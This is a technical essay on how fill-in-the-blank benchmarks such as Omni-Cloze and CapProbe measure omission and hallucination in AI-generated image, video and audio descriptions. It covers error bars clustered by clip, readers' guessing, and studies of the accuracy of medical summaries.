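Among models that describe sound alone, coverage does explain the whole difference in wrong-choice rates. Ma and colleagues also trained one of these, Audio-Captioner. On the blanks about sound, it had the highest wrong-choice rate of the nine models, 5.05 per cent, compared with 2.84 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio. But the error rate among answered blanks was 9.4 per cent for both. Audio-Captioner got 48.6 per cent of the blanks right and GPT-4o Audio 27.3 per cent, so Audio-Captioner's extra wrong choices came with a proportional number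 of extra right ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash offers a comparison of a model with itself. When it received only the sound, its descriptions led to the right answer for 35.8 per cent of the blanks about sound. When it received the pictures as well, this dropped to 18.4 per cent. The wrong-choice rate halved, from 4.3 to 2.1 per cent, which looks like progress against hallucination. But the error among answered blanks barely moved, from 10.7 to 10.2 per cent. The model was about as reliable as before and mentioned far fewer sounds, perhaps because the pictures took up most of the description. (Gemini 2.0 Flash went the other way, from 12.3 to 24.8 per cent, so this isn't a general effect of adding pictures.)

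### Sight, sound and both together

Omni-Cloze also reports separate accuracies for the three kinds of blank. For Omni-Captioner they are 50.2 per cent on visual blanks, 52.8 on blanks about sound and 62.7 on those that need both. Their simple average is 55.2 per cent, but the published total is 53.5, because the benchmark pools all blanks and the three kinds are not equally common. Weighting by the 30,340 visual, 26,875 audio and 12,985 combined blanks gives the right total:

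(30,340 × 50.2 + 26,875 × 52.8 + 12,985 × 62.7) / 70,200 = 53.5

The same calculation reproduces the totals of the other seven models. This helps check the published table for errors such as swapped columns, which would often produce a different total.

All eight models did best on the blanks labelled as needing both sight and sound, but many of these blanks don't seem to need both. In the example passages, they include the name of a bowler in an on-screen caption, the logo on a sleeve and the colour of a cutting board, all of which a person could see with the sound off. Others concern the central action, such as the players' high-fives, which any description is likely to mention. A high score on these blanks is therefore weak evidence that a model connects what it hears with what it sees.

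Later papers often publish only the accuracies. The *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists a total accuracy of 45.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. The wrong-choice rate could then be anything from zero to 54.7 per cent, so the accuracy alone doesn't separate omission from hallucination, which the test was designed to do.

Accuracies from different papers are also hard to compare. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) introduces a method for training models to describe sound and tests it on the audio blanks of Omni-Cloze, with both sound and pictures as input. It reports 54.5 per cent for Omni-Captioner and 44.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Ma and colleagues report 52.8 and 36.1. Differences in the benchmark version, prompts or reader could be responsible. The eight-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than many of the gaps between models. The new method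 reached 58.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.5, and these figures are most safely compared with others in the same paper.

### Results on CapProbe

Huang and colleagues asked thirteen models to describe the 346 images in CapProbe, all with the same prompt, "Please describe this image in detail." The reader was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. In the table below, the wrong-choice rate is the share answered minus the accuracy, and all figures except the lengths are percentages.

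| Model | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered | Wrong choice | Tokens per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 5.0 | 561 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 67.7 | 93.2 | 4.6 | 433 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9 | 66.3 | 93.3 | 4.5 | 409 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 61.1 | 65.7 | 93.0 | 4.6 | 553 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.4 | 65.1 | 92.8 | 4.7 | 529 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.4 | 62.8 | 93.1 | 4.4 | 447 |
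| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 93.0 | 4.2 | 401 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.9 | 59.9 | 93.3 | 4.0 | 303 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1 | 59.4 | 92.7 | 4.3 | 409 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 93.4 | 3.9 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 348 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 | 93.9 | 3.1 | 222 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 36.4 | 94.5 | 2.0 | 173 |

Accuracy when answered varies by less than two points, from 92.7 to 94.5 per cent, while the share answered ranges from 36 to 74 per cent. Gemini's accuracy is twice that of GPT-4o, and the identity splits this factor into two ratios. The reader answered 2.02 times as many questions from Gemini's descriptions as from GPT-4o's, and was right 0.99 times as often when it answered. A model's rank on CapProbe therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the tested details it mentions.

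Per answered question, GPT-4o's error rate is 5.5 per cent and Gemini's is 6.7 per cent. Their wrong-choice rates, 2.0 and 5.0 per cent, are again misleading because they might suggest that Gemini hallucinates two and a half times as much.

Models that write equally long descriptions can still differ in coverage. Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-8B both averaged 409 tokens per image, but the reader could answer 66.3 per cent of the questions from the larger model's descriptions and 59.4 per cent from the smaller one's. The request did not specify a length, so each model wrote its default amount. A low share of answered questions may therefore mean that a model failed to detect the details, or only that it writes two paragraphs by default when asked for a detailed description.

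All the models tested by category did better at recognizing things and describing the scene as a whole than at counting, describing attributes such as colour and material, or identifying camera features such as the angle of view. Few people describing a photograph would mention the camera angle unprompted, so the poor result there may again be due as much to what descriptions usually leave out as to what the models can perceive.

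To compare models that write at different lengths, Huang and colleagues also measure density, which is the accuracy for one image divided by the number of tokens in its description, times 1,000. Gemini averages 1.34, or about 13 percentage points of accuracy per 100 tokens, and GPT-5.5 averages 2.53, or about 25 points per 100 tokens.

The average over images weights every image equally. Global density instead weights each image by its number of questions times the length of its description, which is roughly the amount of text the reader has to process. It is lower than the simple average for all thirteen models, so images with long descriptions and many questions tended to have lower densities. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the densities divided by their average, measures how much a model's density varies between images. It ranged from 0.27 for Gemini to 0.57 for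 GPT-4o.

Density is a flawed measure of quality because it favours short descriptions. The first sentence usually contains the plainest facts, and each further sentence adds less. A model that wrote one 20-token sentence per image and got 10 per cent of the questions right would have a density of 5.0, about twice the best average in the study, while telling the user little. Huang and colleagues therefore plot global density against the share of questions answered. Five models have no competitor that beats them on both measures: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-4o is not among them because GPT-5.5's descriptions covered more and had a higher global density.

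Error rates per answered question are lower on CapProbe than on Omni-Cloze, where the best model's rate was 9.5 per cent. But CapProbe uses still images without sound, its reader has stricter instructions, and most of the models are newer, so the difference is weak evidence about whether hallucination has become rarer.

### Why error bars should count clips, not blanks

Neither benchmark's table of results has error bars. With tens of thousands of blanks, they might seem unnecessary. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p, measured on N independent blanks, is

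√(p × (1 − p) / N)

For Omni-Captioner, p is 0.535 and N is 70,200. The standard error is 0.19 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 points, on either side of p.

But the formula assumes that the blanks are independent, and blanks from the same clip are not. Bad lighting in a clip will lower a model's score on all of that clip's visual blanks. A model that detects the crowd chanting "Sherman" will probably get all three blanks about the chant right, and one that doesn't will miss all three.

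*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about reading tests with several questions on one passage, and recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results on the same passage correlate. The clustered error equals the ordinary one when those results are unrelated, and each passage counts as a single observation when they are always identical.

Grouping by clip, rather than by subject or type of blank, follows from how the benchmark was built. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that clustering depends on how researchers drew their sample or assigned their treatments. Ma and colleagues first picked clips and then produced about thirty blanks for each, so if another team repeated the exercise with new videos, the blanks would change about thirty at a time. Someone who cares only about these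 2,340 clips can ignore this source of error, but most people want to know how a model will do on similar clips.

The effect is easy to estimate when every clip has the same number of blanks, m. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two blanks from the same clip. The standard error then grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With m = 30, the margin around Omni-Captioner's 53.5 per cent would be as follows:

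| Correlation within a clip (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent blanks | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70,200 | ±0.4 |
| 0.1 | 18,000 | ±0.7 |
| 1 | 2,340 | ±2.0 |

The true correlation is unknown, but even in the worst case, chance in which clips were sampled could not explain Omni-Captioner's 14.5-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash are only 0.4 points apart, which is too close to tell from these figures which is better.

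Clustering matters more for CapProbe, which has fewer images and more questions about each. Qwen3.7-Plus leads Qwen3.5-397B by 1.2 points. With 74 questions per image and a correlation of just 0.1, the margin on that difference would be about ±2.4 points, and the lead could easily be chance. If all 25,650 questions were independent, the margin would be about ±0.8 points and the lead would look real.

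This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because it treats the two models as if they had described different images. An image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and subtracting the two scores image by image cancels this shared difficulty. The proper test would measure how much the 346 differences vary. For the error rate among answered blanks, where the number of answers also changes from clip to clip, a convenient method is to draw whole clips at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample, and then recalculate the rate. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the rate varies.

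Neither method helps much when there are very few clips or images. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and considers Bayesian intervals based on a model of the clusters as an alternative. CapProbe's 346 images are probably enough for an overall score, but its 37 subjects average only about nine images each. Huang and colleagues call their results by subject descriptive and warn against treating them as stable estimates, even though each is based on hundreds of questions.

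## What a "Not Given" and a wrong choice really show

A generated text loses points only when the reader picks "Not Given" or a wrong choice. Ma and colleagues treat these as two kinds of mistake by the tested model, and write that the "Not Given" option allows "a direct breakdown of model errors". Huang and colleagues use almost the same option in CapProbe, but warn that the resulting rates are "not validated labels" of omission and hallucination. The warning is justified, because very different texts can lead the reader to the same choice.

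### What the text contains and what the reader picks

Under the usual interpretation, a correct choice means the text states the fact correctly, "Not Given" means it omits the fact, and a wrong choice means it states the fact incorrectly. The table below compares the reader's choice with what the text contains. A cross marks combinations where this interpretation fails, and a question mark marks those where it is debatable.

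| Statement in the text | Reader picks the right answer | Reader picks "Not Given" | Reader picks a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fair | ✗ The reader overlooked the statement | ✗ The reader mixed up two details, or two options are true |
| False | ✗ The reader guessed, or chose the nearest option | ✗ No option matches the statement | Fair |
| Vague or ambiguous | ? The reader filled in the rest | ? The text gives part of the detail | ✗ The reader filled in the rest wrongly |
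| None | ✗ Lucky guess | Fair | ✗ Unlucky guess |

Only three of the twelve combinations fit the usual interpretation exactly. These three are probably the most common, since a competent reader should usually find a plain statement and match it to an option. But wrong choices are rare on these benchmarks, so misclassifying even a few blanks can change the hallucination rate a lot.

Some of the crosses come from the reader's own mistakes. The reader has to look up about thirty details in one call, often in a long description, so it will sometimes overlook a sentence. It may also accept a near match. If a description gives a bowling ball's speed as 18.5 miles per hour and one option is 18.6, the reader may choose that option, and a false figure earns a point. A better reader would make fewer such mistakes, but the main problem arises even when the reader makes none.

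### False statements that match no option

If a description calls a blue bicycle orange and "orange" is not one of the options, a careful reader picks "Not Given", and the test counts a false statement as an omission.

Let f be the share of all blanks about which the text makes a false statement, and let m be the share of those statements that match a distractor. If the reader always follows the text, then

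- wrong-choice rate = f × m
- false statements counted as omissions = f × (1 − m)

For example, if f is 10 per cent and m is 0.6, the wrong-choice rate is 6 per cent, and the other 4 per cent are counted as omissions. If the text also leaves out 40 per cent of the details, the not-given rate is 44 per cent and the accuracy is 50 per cent.

The accuracy is correct whatever the value of m, because a false statement scores nothing whether it leads to a wrong choice or to "Not Given". The not-given rate overstates omission only slightly, at 44 per cent instead of 40. The wrong-choice rate has the largest relative error, because it misses four in ten of the false statements. The error rate among answered blanks is also too low, at 6 out of 56 (10.7 per cent), when 10 of the 60 statements (16.7 per cent) are false.

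This can rank two models in the wrong order. A model with f at 10 per cent and m at 0.6 has a wrong-choice rate of 6 per cent. A second model with f at 8 per cent and m at 0.9 has a rate of 7.2 per cent, so the second model looks less truthful although it makes fewer false statements.

The value of m depends heavily on the kind of detail. In the bowling passage, the options for where Jakob Butturff wears an earring are left ear, right ear, both and none. Any false statement about this will match a distractor, so m is 1. The options for the speed of his ball are 16.8, 18.6, 19.3 and 20.1 miles per hour. A model that misreads the screen could produce dozens of other figures, most of which would match none of the options. Mistakes about left and right will therefore tend to show up as hallucinations, and misread numbers as omissions. The reader chose "Not Given" for the speed, which could mean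 that the description didn't mention it or gave a figure outside the list.

Nobody has published m for Omni-Cloze, but it is easy to see how much depends on it. On the version with 2,320 clips, where the results differ somewhat from those on the larger version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions led to a right answer for 43.6 per cent of the blanks, "Not Given" for 51.1 and a wrong choice for 5.2. For Omni-Captioner the figures were 56.4, 33.2 and 10.4 per cent. If every wrong choice came from a false statement, dividing the wrong-choice rate by m would give f:

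| m | f for Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | f for Omni-Captioner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 0.6 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 0.4 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

If m is the same for both models, Omni-Captioner makes false statements about twice as many blanks as Gemini. If m were 1 for Omni-Captioner and 0.5 for Gemini, both would make false statements about the same number of blanks. A difference that large seems unlikely on the same blanks, but smaller ones are quite possible. A language model wrote the distractors to look like plausible mistakes, and some models' mistakes may resemble those distractors more than others' do.

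There is some evidence that invented details end up among the unanswered questions. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests image descriptions with multiple-choice questions that a reader can decline to answer. It compared ordinary long descriptions with ones written from prompts that hinted at the benchmark's categories of detail. With the hints, the share of questions answered fell by 8.8 per cent on average and accuracy by 10.8 per cent. Both measures got worse in 23 of 25 categories. According to *CaptionQA*, the hints pushed models to make up details, and readers found these unreliable and declined to answer.

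A reader that never sees the image can't know that a detail is false, but it could still decline to answer because the invented detail matched no option or contradicted another sentence. The drop would also appear if the hints led models to leave out more of what the questions asked about, so this evidence is only suggestive. In the same study, readers declined over 70 per cent of the questions in some categories when the descriptions were short, which the study attributed to missing information. That is surely right for short texts, but it means that "Not Given" can reflect either omission or invention.

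Other tests put the orange bicycle in the opposite category. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video descriptions, counts an event mentioned with the wrong action, person or object as a hallucination, not an omission. The usual practice in fill-in tests has not changed, however. The *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* introduces a test with 8,000 questions about videos, each with four specific options and "Not Mentioned", and still takes "Not Mentioned" as a sign that the description omits the evidence. With GPT-4o's descriptions, 26.2 per cent of answers were right, 71.3 per cent were "Not Mentioned" and the remaining 2.5 per cent were wrong choices. If just one in 28 of the "Not Mentioned" answers hid a false statement, the number of false statements would double.

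A sixth option, such as "The text gives a different answer", would solve most of this problem. The reader would choose it for the orange bicycle, and the test could count that choice as a hallucination. The option would need testing, because the reader might also choose it when it fails to recognise a paraphrase.

### True statements that lead to a wrong choice

The test can also record an omission as a hallucination. In the bowling passage, the reader wrongly answered "Turbo" for the logo on Kyle Sherman's sleeve, but that answer may have come from a true statement about another logo on his shirt. If so, the description left out the sleeve logo.

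The same may have happened with the crowd's first chant. The correct answer is "Jakob", but the reader chose "L.A. X", Jakob Butturff's team. Any good description of the match would mention the team. If this one mentioned only that L.A. X supporters were chanting, it was true but incomplete, and "L.A. X" seemed to fit the blank.

Such cases are a side effect of good distractors. When a question about Butturff's ball speed offers Sherman's as an option, choosing it can mean that the model confused the two men in its description, or that the description was accurate and the reader confused them.

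Vague wording causes a different problem. The vegan food passage has a blank for the colour of a "dark" chunky filling in some dough. The correct answer is purple, but the reader chose brown. The model may have described the filling as brown, an ordinary mistake. Or it may have written something like "a dark, chocolate-like filling", which the reader turned into a colour. Even a person could hesitate between dark purple and dark brown in a short shot.

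The other wrong choice in that passage was in a quotation. The man says he wants to "hook" his peanuts up with pizzazz, and the reader chose "season" instead of "hook". This is wrong because the blank tests his exact words, but a description could correctly paraphrase him as wanting to season the peanuts.

The two passages contain six wrong choices. Two look like plain errors, giving the right leg instead of the left in Sherman's follow-through and a team total of 136 instead of 146. The other four could each have come from a statement that was true, vague or loosely worded. Six blanks are too few to show how often this happens, and someone has to read the sentence behind each choice to tell which explanation is correct.

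The OmniFysics test requires its four specific options to be mutually exclusive. This should prevent cases such as tamari and soy sauce, where two options are true at once. It doesn't help with the "Turbo" case, because the two logos are different and only their positions are in doubt.

### When leaving something out is a mistake

Even a correctly identified omission isn't always a fault. A model that has to describe an image in detail should mention as much as it can, so it's reasonable for a missing detail to lower its score. A summary, however, is meant to leave details out. If the blanks came from random facts in a twenty-page report, an excellent one-page summary would get "Not Given" for most of them. Whoever writes the test therefore has to decide which facts the summary needs to contain and limit the blanks to those.

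The definition of an omission can greatly change the results. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected 1,144 video descriptions by six models and labelled each mistake by type. They counted an omission only if the text lacked a central event or other information needed to describe the clip adequately, so missing background details did not count. Each model had written a one-paragraph overview and a timeline of shorter scenes. In the timelines, annotators found factual errors in 33.9 per cent of the descriptions and important omissions in 17.9 per cent. The overviews had fewer of both, and factual errors were again about twice as common as important omissions.

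On Omni-Cloze, "Not Given" outnumbers wrong choices by about ten to one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different clips and models, and one counts descriptions while the other counts blanks, so the figures are not directly comparable. But much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as an omission. For example, a person who watches a bowling match would rarely fault a description for leaving out the ball's rate of spin.

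Medicine offers a closer look at summaries, because doctors can list what a document ought to contain. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, studied summaries for newborn babies leaving intensive care. Clinicians drew up a list of 72 fields, such as how long a baby received antibiotics. The researchers left out fields that did not apply to a baby or for which its records had no evidence. They then compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries with the full records of 401 admissions:

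| Summaries | Omissions | Unsupported statements | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 1,010 | 31 | 43 |
| Doctor-written | 2,703 | 54 | 112 |

A contradiction here means that the summary and the record both cover a field but disagree. The orange bicycle would belong in this column. Comparing the summary directly with the record, without a list of options, makes it possible to distinguish a contradiction from an omission.

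The error counts also depend heavily on which items are on the list. Vital signs account for 1,073 of the doctors' errors, mostly omissions, but only 148 of the AI system's. The system's software inserted the ranges of vital signs automatically. A doctor who left out a baby's blood pressure may have forgotten it or may have thought nobody would need it after discharge; either way, it counts as the same error. The same OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the AI summaries and scored both sets, so the size of the gap should be interpreted with caution.

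Agreeing on which facts are essential is hard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a collection of notes on medical consultations, each with one known error, to test whether AI judges notice missing facts. Because a concise note can legitimately leave out much of a conversation, they removed only facts they had classed as core, and also graded how much each loss would matter. When two models graded importance without written criteria, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.662. Anyone who writes blanks for a summary would need similar criteria.

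The main result of Fox and colleagues supports the basic design of a fill-in test. They gave eight versions of an AI judge the consultation and two notes to score, one intact and one with an error. The judges ranked the notes correctly in 79 to 94 per cent of cases when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was a missing fact, where chance would give 50 per cent. A general question about whether anything is missing doesn't tell a judge which facts to look for.

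A model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. This method flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7 per cent of the intact ones. The best of the eight simpler judges that gave scores flagged 8.3 and 6.5 per cent respectively. A passage with blanks works similarly, since each blank identifies a detail to look for and the reference text already supplies the list. But the listing method still missed three quarters of the notes with a missing fact, so omissions are not easy to find even with specific questions.

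Neither rate measures how much a mistake matters. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on AI summaries of patients' records. They reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, but one hallucination described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment. A blank with the options mild, moderate and severe would catch this error, but the test would give it the same weight as getting the colour of a bowling shirt wrong.

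### A breakdown of choices or of errors

In Ma and colleagues' breakdown, the program divides the lost points into two groups using only the reader's choices, so anyone with the same choices will get the same totals. To treat those choices as the tested model's errors, one has to assume that the reader finds every relevant statement, that the options include every false one, and that each statement is specific enough to match an option.

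Ma and colleagues concede that their test can't reliably measure content that has nothing to do with the clip. They think the "Not Given" option covers false information about something that is in the clip. The orange bicycle shows that this is too optimistic, because the test detects false information only if the wrong value is on the list.

Huang and colleagues are more careful, writing that frequent use of the fifth option may reflect missing details or a cautious reader. They add that judge errors, ambiguous descriptions and lucky guesses can affect accuracy on the answered questions.

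Their own results support this. Reading Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions, Qwen3-32B answered "Not mentioned" to 26.3 per cent of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 78.2 per cent correctly from the same descriptions, which leaves at most 21.8 per cent for "Not mentioned". The same details were missing in both cases. Huang and colleagues think the readers differ mainly in how readily they decline to answer.

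"Proxy" is therefore the better word, but a proxy can still be useful when differences are large. Gemini 2.5 Pro's not-given rate on Omni-Cloze is 17.9 points higher than Omni-Captioner's. For hidden false statements to explain this, Gemini would have to be wrong about at least 23 per cent of all blanks, or more than a third of those its descriptions addressed. It is much more likely that its descriptions leave out more. But a difference of one or two points between two wrong-choice rates could easily come from the options, the reader or a few badly placed logos.

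### Checking the labels by hand

People could settle the question by comparing a sample of the reader's choices with the generated texts and the clips:

1. Draw separate samples of right answers, "Not Given" answers and wrong choices, from as many clips as possible.
2. Show two annotators the blank and the generated text, but not the reader's choice. Each one independently copies out any sentence that addresses the detail.
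3. Show them the clip, and have them mark the statement as correct, false or vague, or record that there is none.
4. Have a third person resolve disagreements, and report how often the first two agreed.

Reading the text before watching the clip matters, because someone who already knows the bicycle is blue may read that colour into a vague sentence. Checking the clip also matters, because the listed answer may be wrong.

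The labels can then correct the published rates. Let a, b and c be the shares of "Not Given" answers, wrong choices and right answers for which the text in fact made a false statement about the detail. With G, W and R now standing for the three rates, the share of blanks with a false statement is

f = a × G + b × W + c × R

Suppose, to take an invented example, that annotators found that a was 5 per cent, b was 80 per cent and c was 1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then f would be 2.6 + 4.2 + 0.4, or 7.2 per cent, compared with a published hallucination rate of 5.2 per cent. The same calculation for blanks that the text did not address would give the true omission rate.

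The "Not Given" sample is the most important one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a medical study by the team behind the missing-facts test, shows why people should check the cases that a system has cleared. AI reviewers examined 5,898 possible errors in 565 AI-written notes and upheld 618. A physician then judged 21 upheld and 9 rejected cases without knowing which were which. The physician agreed with 20 of the 21 upheld cases, but also considered all nine rejected cases to be genuine failures. The nine came from cases that the reviewers had rated as important, so they were not typical rejections, but a check of only the upheld cases would have missed them.

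The annotators' written instructions matter just as much. When Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer lenient instructions instead of strict ones, the share of possible errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Instructions may influence people less, but human annotators also need a rule for cases such as "a dark filling".

The annotation by Khedia and colleagues is a good model in some respects, because they fixed their categories in advance and had a second person review every correction. Annotators recorded camera mistakes in 2.7 per cent of descriptions when reading the overviews, and in 12.8 per cent when reading the timelines scene by scene. The timelines had a separate field for the camera, which explains part of the gap, but annotators also recorded every other kind of mistake more often. This is a reason to ask annotators about one blank at a time. However, the second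 person saw the first one's work, so the study does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

An AI model would be a poor substitute for the annotators. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people correct 1,000 long image descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro, then planted false details in the corrected versions. When other models were asked to mark the false words, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 66 per cent of the planted ones but only 12 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's own. The check therefore needs human annotators and real mistakes, because a reader or judge that does well on planted errors may still miss most of those that models actually make.

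The work would be manageable. If a is around 5 per cent, about 460 "Not Given" answers, each from a different clip, would be enough to estimate it to within 2 points. "Not Given" answers make up about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's blanks, so this would add about 1 point of uncertainty to f. Halving that uncertainty would take about 1,800 answers, far fewer than the 26,062 questions that CapProbe's annotators checked.

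## Guessing without the generated text, and the control runs that reveal it

A correct choice earns the generated text a point even if the reader found the answer in the rest of the passage or in the list of options. For example, if the bicycle passage has a blank for the kind of shop the woman stops outside, and she later walks "back into the bakery", the reader can fill the blank even if the generated description never mentions a shop.

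### Answers elsewhere in the passage

The vegan food passage in Omni-Cloze has two blanks that give away each other's answers. Near the beginning, it quotes the narrator as saying that veganism can be "extra [9] and innovative", and the last sentence repeats the quotation as "extra delicious and [30]". The reader filled both correctly. It also chose "peanuts" for a blank that comes after two mentions of peanuts. So three of its 12 correct answers for this clip could be found without the description. In the bowling passage, the answer to the first blank is the venue's name, which appears on a banner in the last sentence.

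The reader may still have found these answers in the description, because it failed to use other similar clues. It chose "Not Given" for the macaroni and cheese on the burger, although the passage later mentions "the mac and cheese". In the restaurant passage, it missed "wild" in "Pretty [19]", although the next sentence contains "pretty wild".

A passage can also narrow the choice without containing the answer. In "Coming Up Next: DALLAS vs [21]", one option is Dallas, which can be ruled out because a team can't play itself. The bowling passage gives the speed and spin of Kyle Sherman's ball, which rules out the strongest distractors for the blanks about Jakob Butturff's ball.

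Ma and colleagues allow the reader to infer details from "the given information", which the reader could reasonably take to include the passage. Telling the reader to use only the description would remove the ambiguity, though a reader might not always follow that instruction.

### Clues in the options

Language models can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three well-known tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, a test about how everyday situations continue. Meta's LLaMA-2 chose correctly from HellaSwag's four options 58.5 per cent of the time.

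Balepur and colleagues tried three explanations:

- **Memory.** The models might have seen the tests during training. To check, the researchers showed them each question with four identical options, or with no text in the options, so that only a memorised letter could help. The models did hardly better than the baseline.
- **Preferences for certain answers.** The researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. In several cases the models did worse than when they saw the whole list, so they must also have compared the options with each other.
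- **Working out the question.** The models first wrote a question that would fit the options, and then answered it. In 43 cases on a school science test, LLaMA-2 chose the right answer after writing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42 per cent of those cases its question meant the same as the original.

An example from Omni-Cloze shows how the second explanation could work. The four options for the speed of Butturff's ball include 16.8 and 18.6 miles per hour. A reader might suspect that the test-maker made one by swapping two digits of the other, and so narrow the four options to those two.

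HellaSwag was the only one of the three tests that combined human-written answers with model-written distractors, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that differences in style revealed the answers. Omni-Cloze has a milder version of this mismatch, since its answers come from a text that people have corrected, while a language model invents the distractors. However, a one-word answer such as "red" has very little style to recognise.

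Newer models can still guess answers from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent this way on the same school science test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34 per cent accuracy from the options alone on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that researchers wrote with help from language models. Chance would give 10 per cent.

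A reader in a fill-in test has even more information to guess from, because it sees the sentence around each blank as well as the options. However, the models in these experiments had to choose an answer. A reader that can choose "Not Given" may recognise the most likely option and still not pick it.

### How readily models reject every option

The evidence is mixed on whether models decline to answer when they should. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about images, each with "None of the above" as its last option. The researchers also ran two tests in which that option was always correct, and both resemble situations that a reader faces.

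One control run kept the image but removed the correct answer from the list. The model could see the detail, but no option matched it, much as when a description calls the bicycle orange and orange is not an option. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL rejected the list only 28.9 per cent of the time, although it had scored 72.2 per cent on the ordinary test. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which had the best score on the ordinary test, did so 0.06 per cent of the time, and several models never did.

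In the other control run, the researchers replaced every image with random noise, so the model had no information, like a reader whose description doesn't mention the bicycle's colour. Qwen2.5-VL rejected all the listed answers 90.5 per cent of the time, but Microsoft's Phi-4 did so only 28.2 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL can therefore recognise missing information fairly reliably, while Phi-4 usually guesses. Their ordinary scores, 72.2 and 67.3 per cent, would not have revealed this difference.

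These were fairly small models looking at images, whereas the reader in a fill-in test works with text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested recent models on text, again with every correct option removed. The models chose "None of the above" in 93 to 100 per cent of cases when the remaining options came from unrelated questions, and in 79 to 88 per cent when they were the original distractors from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On lists from a data set about the European Court of Human Rights, they chose it in only 7 to 37 per cent of cases.

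Omni-Cloze needs plausible distractors to catch mistakes in the description, but plausible distractors also encourage guessing. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that switching to implausible options did not solve the problem, because models then rejected the list more often, including when it contained the right answer.

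The reader's confidence would not reliably reveal its guesses either. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models answered multiple-choice questions about videos. When the correct answer was removed, they were almost as confident in a wrong option as they had been in their original choices.

### What guessing does to the rates

Suppose a description gives the right answer for 50 per cent of the blanks, makes a false statement about 5 per cent and doesn't mention the other 45 per cent. A reader that never guesses will report exactly these figures. Another reader guesses on a fifth of the unmentioned details, or 9 per cent of all blanks. With four specific options and no clues, a quarter of its guesses will be right:

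- accuracy = 50 + 9 × 0.25 = 52.25 per cent
- wrong-choice rate = 5 + 9 × 0.75 = 11.75 per cent
- not-given rate = 45 − 9 = 36 per cent

The description hasn't changed, but its "hallucination rate" has more than doubled.

If the passage or the options contain clues, more of the guesses will be right. The next table shows the same description and the same amount of guessing, with all figures in per cent:

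| Guesses that are right | Accuracy | Not given | Wrong choice | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 50 | 45 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 52.25 | 36 | 11.75 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 54.5 | 36 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| 90 | 58.1 | 36 | 5.9 | 9.2 |

Blind guessing mainly makes the description look less truthful, while guessing with good clues makes it look more complete. The second effect is harder to notice because the wrong-choice rate and the error among answered blanks stay close to their true values.

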